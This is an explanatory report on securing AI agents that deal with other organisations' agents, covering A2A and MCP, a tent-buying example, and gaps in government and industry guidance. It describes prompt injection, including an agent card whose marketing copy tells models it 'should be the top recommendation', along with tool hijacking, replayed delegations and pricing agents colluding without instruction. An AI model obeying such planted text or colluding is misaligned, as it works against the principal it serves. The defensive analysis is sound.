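# Security guidance for AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents

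## What changes when two agents answer to different organisations?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, excludes anything without this loop, such as a single prompt or a fixed sequence of model calls. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process claims and buy supplies.

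Security guidance for agents covers who may instruct them, which systems they may access, what to log and how to shut them down. Most of it assumes that one organisation can set rules for, identify, monitor and stop every agent in the system. This single-owner assumption holds while a company's agents deal only with each other, but fails once one of them buys from, sells to or shares data with another company's agent.

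Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty agent is an agent in the same dealing that acts for a different principal. A network address cannot fully establish which agent is acting, for whom and under what authority (Li, Li and colleagues, *Agentic Communication Networks*, 2026).

An agent gets its authority by delegation. For example, a purchasing manager lets an agent spend up to a limit, and that agent hands part of the job to another. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. Each grant should pass on no more authority than the giver holds. A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to agree to or buy, and a counterparty may well want to check the mandate before closing a deal.

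A trust boundary is the line at which data, instructions or authority pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Ordinary text that crosses this line can do damage when a language model reads it, because the model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's product description in the same stream of input and cannot reliably tell them apart. A prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

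Text that manipulates an agent can look like ordinary marketing rather than an attack. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, collected the descriptions that companies publish for their agents. The description of Einstein, a cryptocurrency analytics agent, included a sentence in its marketing copy directing that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for tools of its kind. A human buyer would read that as advertising, but a model choosing between services may follow it.

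### How an agent reaches a tool, and how it reaches another agent

Two open protocols matter here, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. Under the official MCP architecture, a host application (the program in which the agent runs) creates a separate client for each server it uses. The host controls the connections and keeps the servers apart. The servers expose tools (such as a function that looks up stock levels), resources (such as a file of past orders) and prompts. A tool has a described input and output, and the agent calls it much as any program calls a function.

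Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for cases where the system at the other end does its own planning. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses a restaurant to show how MCP and A2A divide the work. The manager's agent reads the inventory system through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents to find an ingredient. A supplier's agent may suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out.

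An A2A exchange usually starts when the caller's software reads an Agent Card, a file that the company running the other agent publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card gives the agent's name, description, skills and the addresses where it accepts messages. It may also include the publisher's cryptographic signature and instructions for how callers must authenticate, but the specification requires neither. The caller's software then picks the first listed interface that it supports and sends a message containing text, data or a link.

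The remote agent may answer a simple question directly. For longer work it opens a task, which has an identifier, a history and a state (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A task can be submitted or working. It can pause for more input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The remote agent returns the task's output, such as a quotation, as an artifact. The caller can follow progress by asking at intervals, keeping a connection open or giving the remote agent an address for notifications.

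A2A by design does not give the caller access to the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This helps companies protect trade secrets, but it means the caller must rely on the claims in the agent's card. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still misdescribe the agent. A2A also does not carry the identity of the person behind a request. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, encountered this gap with agents that all belonged to one company.

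### A buyer and a supplier

Suppose a retailer is 100 tents short and has a procurement agent buy them for up to $94 each. A tent maker's sales agent may accept as little as $86. These figures come from the MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026), an account of a prototype in which one buyer's agent negotiated with four suppliers' agents, each answering to a different company.

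The buyer's agent reads the stock system through MCP, finds the supplier's Agent Card, checks the supplier's credentials and asks for a quote over A2A. The supplier's agent opens a task, consults its own price rules and makes an offer. The agents exchange counter-offers until one side accepts or walks away, and an acceptance commits both companies. Each company controls only its own side of the transaction, whereas a firm that owned both agents would control all of it.

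| | The buyer | The supplier | One firm that owns both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Its own agent's instructions, tool calls and $94 limit; the supplier's card; the messages, task states and artifacts that reach it | Its own agent's instructions, tool calls and $86 floor; the messages that the buyer's agent sends | The instructions, limits, tool calls and logs of both agents |
| Can change | Its own agent's model, instructions, tools and spending limit; its list of acceptable suppliers | Its own agent's model, instructions, tools and price floor; the text of its card | Both agents, their permissions and the format of the messages between them |
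| Can stop | Its own agent, its side of every negotiation and any payment not yet made; it can ask the supplier's agent to cancel an unfinished task | Its own agent and any task running there; it can reject a request | Both agents, whatever they are doing |

The two companies deliberately hide some information from each other. The buyer loses its bargaining position if the supplier learns its $94 limit, but the prototype's builders found it hard to keep such figures private because the agent explains its offers in prose. In their tests, one figure leaked as "9.168k" and, another time, in full-width digits.

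Other limits on what each company can see are simply drawbacks. The two companies have no shared log. Each keeps a signed record of its own half of the conversation, so anyone who wants to prove what was agreed has to compare the two records. If the supplier swaps the model behind its sales agent halfway through a negotiation, the buyer may never find out.

A company's power to stop agents also ends at its own boundary. The prototype's kill switch ends all the buyer's current negotiations and withdraws permission to pay on any deal that has not closed, but the suppliers' agents keep running. After a deal closes, neither company can reverse it alone. Reid and colleagues note that a company that wants to reverse it must rely on cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which work at human speed.

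Two agents inside one firm can also miscommunicate, but their owner can fix both. Reid and colleagues describe an office assistant that sends a travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose and omits the departure airport. The booking agent guesses, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. They propose a structured form that makes the booking agent stop and ask when a required field is empty. An owner can impose that form on both of its agents, but the retailer would have to persuade the tent maker to adopt it. The two companies would also have to agree on what each field means, since companies often use the same word for different things (a "delivery date" might be the day goods leave the warehouse or the day they arrive).

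The parties' interests also differ. The office assistant and the booking agent serve the same employer, who gains nothing from a misunderstanding between them, whereas the tent maker gains from every extra dollar the retailer pays. In early runs of the prototype, when the buyer's agent had no competitive rival offer to cite, it settled at $91.88 on average and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. Every deal was within policy, so any single negotiation would have looked like a success. The builders noticed the pattern only because they ran the same negotiation many times.

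### Three settings

How far a company can fix these problems depends on the rules it shares with the other organisation. Reid and colleagues therefore classify dealings between agents as singular, federated or open, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two of the agents involved.

In a singular setting, one organisation governs all the agents. Eon, a cloud data company, has an assistant called Buzz, in which a root agent routes each question to a specialist agent. Schifter reports that when three of the specialists had to move into separate processes, Eon connected them through A2A. A company's use of A2A therefore does not show that it deals with other organisations' agents. A firm that rents an agent from a vendor is also still in a singular setting, since Reid and colleagues treat the firm and its vendor as joint deployers of one agent.

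In a federated setting, several organisations follow shared rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary. Keelvar, for example, runs a platform where companies invite competing bids for goods and freight. Buyers' agents run most of these bidding events, and Holland (2026) reports in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that some suppliers now bid through their own agents. Buyers and suppliers have opposed interests, but both follow the platform's procedure for requests, bids and feedback.

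In an open setting, general law still applies, but the parties have not agreed on how their agents identify themselves, what they record or who may shut them down. For example, the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, asked their agents to interact with agents elsewhere on the internet. The agents set up a public code repository as a point of contact, published machine-readable files so that others could find them, and registered themselves in directories that other agents use.

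The tent purchase could fall into any of these. It would be singular if one group owned the retailer and the tent maker and governed both agents. It would be federated if a standing supply contract or a platform like Keelvar's covered the agents. It would be open if the retailer's agent had just found the tent maker's card and nobody vouched for either side. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish only between closed systems under one control plane and open ones that join agents from many developers. Their division has no separate category for companies that deal under contract, which is how procurement departments do much of their buying.

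A company can also unintentionally end up dealing with agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with services designed for human customers. For example, a customer might send a browser agent to dispute a refund, and the company may not know it is dealing with an agent.

### How common such dealings are

Dealings with an agent on each side were still unusual in 2026, though they were growing fast in some areas of procurement. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about the market in mid-2026, and found two main patterns. Some agents worked internally, on tasks such as coding and research where staff or software could check the output. Others dealt with outsiders but had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Few organisations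 had deliberately connected agents to each other, even internally.

The consultation was small (the acknowledgements thank ten people for it), but other studies had similar findings. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study of twelve companies, found that one had multi-agent pipelines in production. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, based on a survey of more than 200 technology and procurement leaders, found that benefits tended to appear inside the company before they appeared in dealings with suppliers.

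The agents that did negotiate with other companies mostly dealt with people. Pactum's agents bargain with Walmart's suppliers within limits Walmart sets, and Reid and colleagues report that humans still respond for the suppliers. They found much the same in freight, where HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers by phone and email.

Keelvar's figures show that suppliers are beginning to automate too. The platform hosted its first 74 events between buyers' and suppliers' agents in December 2025. In July 2026 it hosted 1,420, about 8% of all events that month. Monthly totals vary widely as individual suppliers switch their agents on, and Holland considers the three-month average of 668 a fairer measure. Growth was fastest where requests are frequent and urgent and prices follow a formula, as in spot freight, parcel delivery and packaging reorders. Holland expects events between agents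 to make up more than half the platform's total by the end of 2027.

Holland founded and runs Keelvar, so the forecast comes from an interested party. The bidding agents also may not be language models. A supplier encodes its pricing logic once, and the agent then applies it to each request, which a conventional program could do. The events show that companies will let software bargain on both sides of a purchase, but they are much weaker evidence of how two language models behave when their principals' interests conflict.

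Agent Cards are rare in the open setting. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced production use in several industries, which is compatible with the low count because an organisation can back the standard and use it only internally, as Eon does.

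The count is probably too low as well. It included only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires, which dates from March 2026, so it would have missed cards in the older format. The probe also could not find agents that companies list in private registries or whose addresses they give directly to partners. Companies that already trade with each other have little reason to advertise their agents to strangers, and nobody has published a count of the dealings they arrange privately.

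## Where does current guidance assume that one organisation owns every agent?

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance on agents. The six include the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, so many security teams will probably treat the guidance as a baseline. Its advice is for the developers, vendors and operators of an agentic system.

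The assumption that one organisation owns every agent is implicit in the controls the agencies recommend, though they never state it. Readers can see it by asking who must operate each control, whose agents it must cover and what happens if another company refuses to cooperate.

### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies tell developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a trusted registry of those identities, and deny access to any agent or key not listed there. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running. The retailer in the tent example can do all of this for its own agents. It could also list the tent maker's sales agent if the tent maker supplied a key and reported every change to it, but it could not check that entry against the agents the tent maker actually runs. If the retailer's agent had only just found the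 tent maker's card, the sales agent would not be listed, so the retailer would have to block the connection and buy its tents elsewhere.

Blocking unknown agents makes sense for a power station's control system, but it stops a procurement agent from dealing with any supplier the company has not already enrolled.

Registries also become laborious when every company keeps its own. If a hundred companies all dealt with each other, each would need 99 entries, or 9,900 in total, even with one agent per company. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many agent risks come from poor governance of trust rather than weak encryption. Its examples include ad hoc allowlists, manual key registration and weak ways of revoking access. A registry that each company fills in by hand for its trading partners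 would have all three problems.

The agencies also want a centralised policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow a request, to check identity and authority every time. This is a feature of zero trust, a security approach that checks each request even if it comes from inside the network. When two companies' agents deal with each other, the retailer's decision point can allow or refuse anything its own agent tries to do and any request that reaches the retailer's systems. The retailer has no say over how the tent maker's agent uses the tent maker's price rules and tools, and if the tent maker has no decision point, the retailer may never find out.

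The agencies recommend unified audit logs for all interactions between agents. An organisation that owns every agent can configure them all to write to one log, but two companies would have to agree on a format, who keeps the log and what to leave out.

Monitoring is harder to apply to another organisation's agent. The agencies advise operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its memory and internal reasoning. A2A hides these from the other side by design. A more open protocol would not help much, because the tent maker would be foolish to share its agent's reasoning, which is likely to contain the $86 floor. The agencies also suggest comparing an agent's objectives with an approved baseline to detect whether it has drifted from its purpose. But the retailer never approved the sales agent's objectives, which include charging the retailer more.

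Another control requires agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. An agent's owner knows what code to expect, but the retailer would need the tent maker to supply a fingerprint of its software and a new one after every release. Even then, the retailer could confirm only that the software had not changed, not that it was trustworthy. Unless the proof also covered the agent's instructions and data, the tent maker could alter the agent's behaviour without changing the code.

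The agencies observe that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids such language. A company can impose that format on its own tools, but other organisations have an incentive to describe their agents persuasively, as the marketing copy for the Einstein agent showed. A buyer's closest substitute is to strip or rewrite the descriptions before passing them to its own model.

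One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the tent purchase. An organisation's agent handles procurement approvals, communicates with vendors, and has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, takes over the agent's excessive privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alerts. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, and that advice applies equally to the retailer. But the attack comes through a tool inside the organisation's own system. The vendors only exchange messages with the agent, and none of the guidance's five scenarios involves an agent run by a vendor or customer.

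### The other guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents (OWASP, 2025). These risks exist whoever owns the agents, but the remedies depend more on ownership. SecureW2's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide to the list, recommends three remedies that security teams can apply now: agent identities with minimal privileges, certificate checks on tools, and mutual TLS between agents.

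In mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present certificates to prove their identity. Two companies can use it if each trusts the certificate authority that issued the other's certificate. The retailer can then confirm that it has reached the tent maker's system, but an authenticated agent can still send misleading or manipulative text. The retailer also cannot set the privileges of the tent maker's agent.

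PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, another vendor's summary, describes an attack in which someone replays an old delegation message to regain access that the original sender no longer has. Inside one company, the owner can cancel the access everywhere at once. Between companies, the tent maker may keep accepting an old message from the retailer's agent until it learns that the retailer has withdrawn the agent's authority. The two companies therefore need to agree on a way to pass on cancellations, or use messages that expire quickly.

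Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closer to addressing the problem. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (published in May 2026 and updated in June) has a new section on systemic and multi-agent risks. IMDA warns that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company cannot inspect the other system. Its example is pricing agents at different organisations that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being instructed to collude.

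The controls still mostly assume that one organisation owns every agent. IMDA recommends that an organisation use a centralised system to issue and track all its agents' identities and permissions, but a company cannot do this for its suppliers' agents. IMDA's sample controls for interactions between agents are limits on shared memory and the use of structured messages instead of free text. Neither would stop two rivals' pricing agents from reading each other's public prices.

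IMDA also advises on external parties, meaning model developers, providers of agents, and hosts of outside tools. It suggests contract terms on security and data protection, disclosures about what the agent can do, and technical features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a provider cannot offer these, the company should consider an alternative or limit what it uses the agent for. This works because the provider is selling the agent to the company. The tent maker has less reason to agree, because its agent works for the tent maker and a log of the agent's tool calls would reveal its price rules. A retailer that buys most of the tent maker's output might still get some of these terms, but a small shop probably would not.

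In two of IMDA's case studies, companies limit what outsiders can do without requiring anything from them. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, uses software from many vendors with agents built in. By default it confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been tested thoroughly. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible. It gave Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions, a curated set of data and had staff vet outsiders' messages before Howard received them. The company expects to drop the vetting as Howard improves. Manual vetting suits an agent that answers questions, but it would remove much of the speed advantage of one that negotiates with four suppliers at once.

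In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked how well organisations manage the risks of interactions with counterparties, including other AI agent systems, and whether agents are already widespread on the open internet. However, it advised respondents with limited time to prioritise nine other questions.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among respondents that fundamental cyber security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Some respondents wanted more guidance on how agents interact. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies significant gaps in guidance on how multi-agent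 systems should interact securely. Other respondents thought mainly of agents within a company. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". That description fits an agent that a company deploys, but a supplier's agent is an outsider that acts for the supplier.

NIST also proposed in 2025 to write control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It planned one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, dividing them by the number of agents rather than by who owns them.

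NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products. In its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on agents used within an enterprise, where the owner has more control over them and can see more of what they do. The candidate uses were office work, security operations and software development. They explicitly excluded external agents from untrusted sources from the initial effort, but said that later stages could cover agents that face the public or belong to individuals.

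The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the project's status as soliciting comments (the page now mostly uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the proposal had "AI"). The page lists a draft project description as a future step, so the practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned is further off, even for agents inside one company.

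OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) is a guide for heads of security. It divides responsibility between the enterprise that uses an agent and the platform that provides the model. It treats other companies as vendors, tool providers or sources of untrusted text, but not as principals with their own agents.

Much of OpenAI's advice still works when an agent deals with outsiders. In its main example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends restricting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. The company running the agent can do both whether the vendor uses a person, a web form or another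 agent.

Revocation depends more on other organisations. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials are separate operations, and advises companies to also check that work already delegated has stopped. Suppose the retailer's agent has given a haulier's agent permission to collect the tents from a warehouse. The retailer can cancel the permission and tell the warehouse, but only the haulier can confirm that its agent has stopped acting on it.

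### Which controls work on another company's agent

The table sorts eleven of these controls by what they require of the other company. A control "holds unchanged" if a company can operate it without the other company's help. It "holds only by agreement" if the other company has to supply something, such as a key or half of a log. It "cannot be applied to a stranger" if it requires authority over the other company's agent or the ability to see inside it.

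| Class | Control | Who must operate it | Whose agents it must cover | If the other company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds unchanged | Narrow, short-lived permissions for each task | The company | Its own | Nothing changes |
| Holds unchanged | Human approval before costly or irreversible actions | The company | Its own | Nothing changes |
| Holds unchanged | Treating all incoming text as untrusted | The company | Its own | Nothing changes, as the control already allows for hostile text |
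| Holds unchanged | A policy check on every request to the company's own systems | The company | Any agent that makes a request | The company can reject the request |
| Holds only by agreement | Mutual authentication of each connection | Both companies | The two agents that connect | The company accepts an unverified agent or gives up the deal |
| Holds only by agreement | A registry that refuses unknown keys | The company, using keys that the other supplies | Every agent that may connect | The registry blocks the agent, and there is no deal |
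| Holds only by agreement | One log of all exchanges between agents | Both companies, or a third party they trust | Both companies' | Each company has a record of its own half |
| Holds only by agreement | Proof of unmodified code | The other company produces it and the company checks it | The other company's | The company may not notice when the agent changes |
| Cannot be applied to a stranger | Monitoring of internal reasoning | Whoever runs the agent | The other company's | The company sees only the messages |
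| Cannot be applied to a stranger | Central issue of identities and permissions | One owner | Every agent in the system | The company controls only what the agent can do in its own systems |
| Cannot be applied to a stranger | Shutting down an agent or restoring an earlier version | Whoever runs the agent | The other company's | The company can only break off contact |

The four controls that hold unchanged are among the most valuable in the guidance because they limit how much an organisation can lose in any dealing. They are less useful for judging whether a deal is good. The retailer could apply all four and still pay $94 a tent, since that price is within its agent's limit and the purchase may be too small to need approval.

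A company also loses something when it refuses to deal. Within one company, the owner can fix an agent that fails a check, and the work can wait. If the retailer insists on proof of unmodified code and the tent maker declines, the retailer has lost a supplier. A company may therefore give up a control that "holds only by agreement" whenever it needs the deal more than the control.

### The case for a narrow scope

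It is reasonable for guidance to focus on agents that belong to one organisation. A head of security can narrow an agent's permissions or add an approval step without asking anyone outside the company, but may not be able to get a supplier to change its logging. Dealings between different companies' agents were also still unusual in 2026, so it made sense to cover the single-owner case first.

An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly covers only "governed" environments, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It excludes adversarial situations and open markets, and leaves business partnerships and competition between separately governed agents to future work. It treats the governed case as an essential foundation for the rest.

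They also showed that a single owner already has plenty to worry about, because a set of agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They identified six ways in which such a system can fail:

- One agent's errors spread to others, which build on them.
- Agents misinterpret each other, lose information or get stuck in a conversational loop.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
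- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes when they should be checking them independently.
- An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Agents that each pursue a reasonable objective produce a poor result overall.

Several of these risks are harder to manage when the agents have different owners. A single owner can look up which model each agent uses and vary them, but two companies may not know that they rely on the same one. A buyer's and a seller's agents normally have conflicting objectives, which would be a design problem inside one company. IMDA's guidance mentions separate owners, but it cites the 2025 report, which deliberately left them out, as a source for its list of multi-agent risks.

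Another defence of the narrow scope is that the guidance does cover outside agents, as third-party components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include "tools and other agents" among these components. They warn of "squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious agent under a name similar to a legitimate agent's. They advise confirming that each component comes from a trusted source, allowing only approved versions of tools and continuing to check them, and admitting only components that the owner fully understands.

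These rules suit an agent that a company installs or rents. The retailer doesn't install the tent maker's agent, and cannot hold it to an approved version or fully understand it. Applied strictly, the last rule would exclude every counterparty agent. The comparison also leaves out the conflict of interest between the two companies. A good component does what its user wants, and the agencies mainly worry that an attacker or a mistake will stop it from doing so. The tent maker's agent may be secure, correctly configured and not malicious, and still try to get the retailer to pay another $8 a tent.

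The agencies could reply that no company should be in this position yet, since they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that followed this advice would not let an agent commit it to a purchase, so it would have little need for guidance on contracts between agents. The missing guidance therefore looks more like a result of caution than an oversight.

The agencies' advice has two weaknesses. First, some tasks that look low-risk still expose an agent to a counterparty. Asking for a quote commits the retailer to nothing, but the reply feeds another party's text into the agent's model, and the request itself may reveal how urgently the retailer needs tents. Second, some companies, including Walmart and the buyers on Keelvar's platform, are going further than the agencies advise. These companies can get useful advice from the agencies on limiting their own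 agents, but very little on what to ask of the other side.

Guidance can reasonably start with agents owned by one organisation, but readers need to know that its scope is limited in this way. Booth and colleagues and the 2025 Gradient Institute report state this limit clearly. The documents from the six agencies and OpenAI do not, so a company could adopt everything in either one and believe that it had also covered its dealings with suppliers' agents.

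### When a customer brings an agent unannounced

All of these defences depend on a company knowing when it is dealing with an outside agent, but a customer or supplier can use one without telling the company. The earlier example of a browser agent disputing a refund shows where the defences fail.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. Only logged-in customers can use it, and the shop's security team planned for human customers. A customer gives a browser agent their password and tells it to get a refund. The browser agent logs in, and the shop's system treats it as the customer because the password is correct. The system doesn't check the registry of trusted agents, because the browser agent hasn't identified itself as an agent. The policy decision point allows the request because customers may ask for refunds on their own orders.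 The log records every message under the customer's name.

According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on comments about the NCCoE project, companies have "little to no control" over the identity of consumers' agents. They may also struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the customer has shared a password with it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Customers will also need a reason to use them, because sharing a password is easier.

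The shop now has two agents with different principals dealing with each other, although it never decided to allow this. It believed it was in a singular setting but is actually in an open one. Controls that apply whoever is asking still work, such as the $50 limit and a limit on the number of requests. Controls that identify agents fail without warning, because the shop has separate entrances for agents and people, and the agent used the one for people. A strict registry could make this more common, because an agent it turns away may still get in through the entrance for people.

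Risk assessments can miss the change too. IMDA judges risk partly by whether an agent can access external systems, and its example of a safer agent can reach only an internal knowledge base. The shop's support agent would rate as lower-risk on that factor if all its tools were internal. But every customer message it reads could come from another company's model, following instructions the shop cannot see.

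Suppliers can do the same. If a carrier negotiates with HappyRobot's agents by email and connects its own agent to its inbox, the emails may look much the same. The buyer has tested its agent on people, who get tired, notice when a conversation is going in circles, and call somebody. Two agents may keep emailing each other, and neither company can adjust both agents.

Software vendors can also add agents to products that a company already uses. MSD restricts agent features in vendors' products by default, and OpenAI advises companies to block any new action that an update makes available until the responsible owner has reviewed it. Both measures rely on the company controlling the connection to the vendor's product, but the shop has no such control over a customer's browser.

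Theft by other organisations' agents is largely a familiar problem. Shops have always dealt with strangers, some of them dishonest, and have faced automated bots for decades. A refund system that can withstand a determined fraudster should also withstand a browser agent. This supports the view that established security practice carries over.

It is less convincing for two other problems. Many systems rely on human customers giving up after a few attempts, but an agent can rephrase a request fifty times with almost no effort from the customer. An agent can also make an honest mistake. If the browser agent accepts store credit when the customer wanted cash, the shop's log shows that the customer agreed. A fraud check would find nothing wrong because nobody committed fraud, even though the agent may have exceeded its authority.

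Adding one recommendation to the guidance could close much of this gap: companies planning their defences should assume that any customer or supplier who can message their agent may be using an agent too.

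## Can zero trust work when nobody owns the whole system?

Zero trust looks like the established security approach best suited to dealing with strangers, because it already assumes that an attacker may be inside the network. The six agencies applied it to AI agents by recommending one centralised decision point, which two separate companies do not share. The original NIST guidance is more flexible. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, narrowly limited decisions about each request on a network that the company treats as compromised.

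### How a zero trust decision works

When a person or program requests a resource, such as a database, an enforcement point in front of the resource intercepts the request. A policy engine decides whether to allow it and logs the decision. A policy administrator then opens or refuses the connection and issues any credential the session needs. If the engine later withdraws approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to cut the connection. The engine and the administrator together form the policy decision point.

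The engine draws on five kinds of evidence:

- the request itself, including the software that sent it
- the requester's identity and privileges
- the condition of the requesting device, such as whether its software is up to date
- the resource's own requirements, such as a second login factor
- outside intelligence about current attacks

Some engines grant a request only if it meets every criterion, while others calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. An engine can also use the requester's history. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. Each request looks harmless by itself, but an engine that counts them can raise an alert when the day's total passes 100.

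The retailer could collect most of this evidence about the tent maker's sales agent. The main gap is the condition of the system behind the agent, because the retailer has to rely on the tent maker's own reports for that. The retailer can partly make up for this by keeping its own history of how the agent behaves towards it.

### What the guidance covers beyond one company

Rose and colleagues say that their principles apply to work inside an organisation or with partner organisations, but not to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders.

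In the paper's scenario for partners, one enterprise runs a database for a joint project, and some employees of another enterprise need to use it. The first enterprise could create special accounts for them, but these soon become hard to manage. The paper favours a federated identity system, in which each enterprise can recognise the other's users. The visitors either install the first enterprise's software on their devices or connect through a web gateway. A gateway is more realistic for a supplier's agent because the supplier doesn't have to install anything, but the first enterprise can then examine the visiting system only while it is connected.

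The scenario needs only one decision because one enterprise owns the resource and the other wants access to it. But in the tent purchase, both sides have resources and make promises. NIST's later practice guide keeps the one-sided framing by treating partners as people who need access to the enterprise's resources.

Rose and colleagues distinguish between anonymous visitors to a public service and its registered customers. Their principles do not directly apply to a web page that anyone can read. For registered customers, a company can set password rules, offer a second login factor and watch for unusual traffic, such as a sudden rise in requests from unknown browsers. The online shop in the refund example could do all this and still fail to detect its customer's browser agent, which may use an ordinary browser.

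### One request, two decision points

Suppose the tent maker's sales agent asks the retailer's procurement agent for next season's sales forecast, and offers to reserve production capacity in return.

The tent maker's decision point first checks whether the sales agent may contact this retailer and offer capacity, and then lets the request out. The retailer's enforcement point intercepts the request on arrival. The retailer's policy engine checks that it came from the tent maker, that this supplier may receive forecasts, and that the agent isn't asking for much more than usual.

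The procurement agent then tries to read the forecast from the retailer's sales database, which triggers another check. The policy might allow the release of monthly totals for tents but not figures for each store, or require a manager's approval. A final check covers the outgoing reply. When the reply arrives, the tent maker decides whether to accept the file and which of its own systems the sales agent may copy it into.

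None of these checks needs a common owner, and they work even if the procurement agent is too trusting. If a message persuades it to send the figures for each store, the retailer's policy still blocks them.

However, neither company's decision point controls what happens to the forecast later. Rose and colleagues note that a decision point cannot apply policies beyond its position in the flow of traffic. The sales agent could use the forecast to work out how badly the retailer needs tents, and hold out for a higher price. The tent maker could forbid this at its own decision point, but it has little reason to.

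Wibowo and Polyzos therefore distinguish access control from usage control, which attaches conditions to data after its release, such as a ban on using it to train models. One way to enforce the conditions is a data space, where a visiting agent works on the data under the data owner's rules without downloading it. Another is a neutral trustee that anonymises the data before passing it on. Both suit large or personal datasets better than a forecast. The sales agent needs to learn only that the retailer expects to sell 500 tents in May, and it can retain that figure even if it can't download the data.

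The two decision points also don't assess the joint commitment. The retailer's policy allows its agent to share forecasts, and the tent maker's policy allows its agent to reserve capacity against a customer's forecast. The tent maker then makes 500 tents and the retailer orders 200. Both decision points approved permitted actions, but neither checked whether the companies understood the forecast in the same way. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security "non-compositional" because safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. The term is mainly meant for attacks and covert collusion, but it also fits an honest misunderstanding.

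The third gap arises when the tent maker's agent forwards the forecast to a fabric mill's agent. The mill never sends the retailer a request, so the retailer's decision point has nothing to check. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers a similar case, in which one company's agent delegates work over A2A to another company's agent and the companies share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log. Each company verifies only its immediate neighbour, and a cancellation by one does not reach the other.

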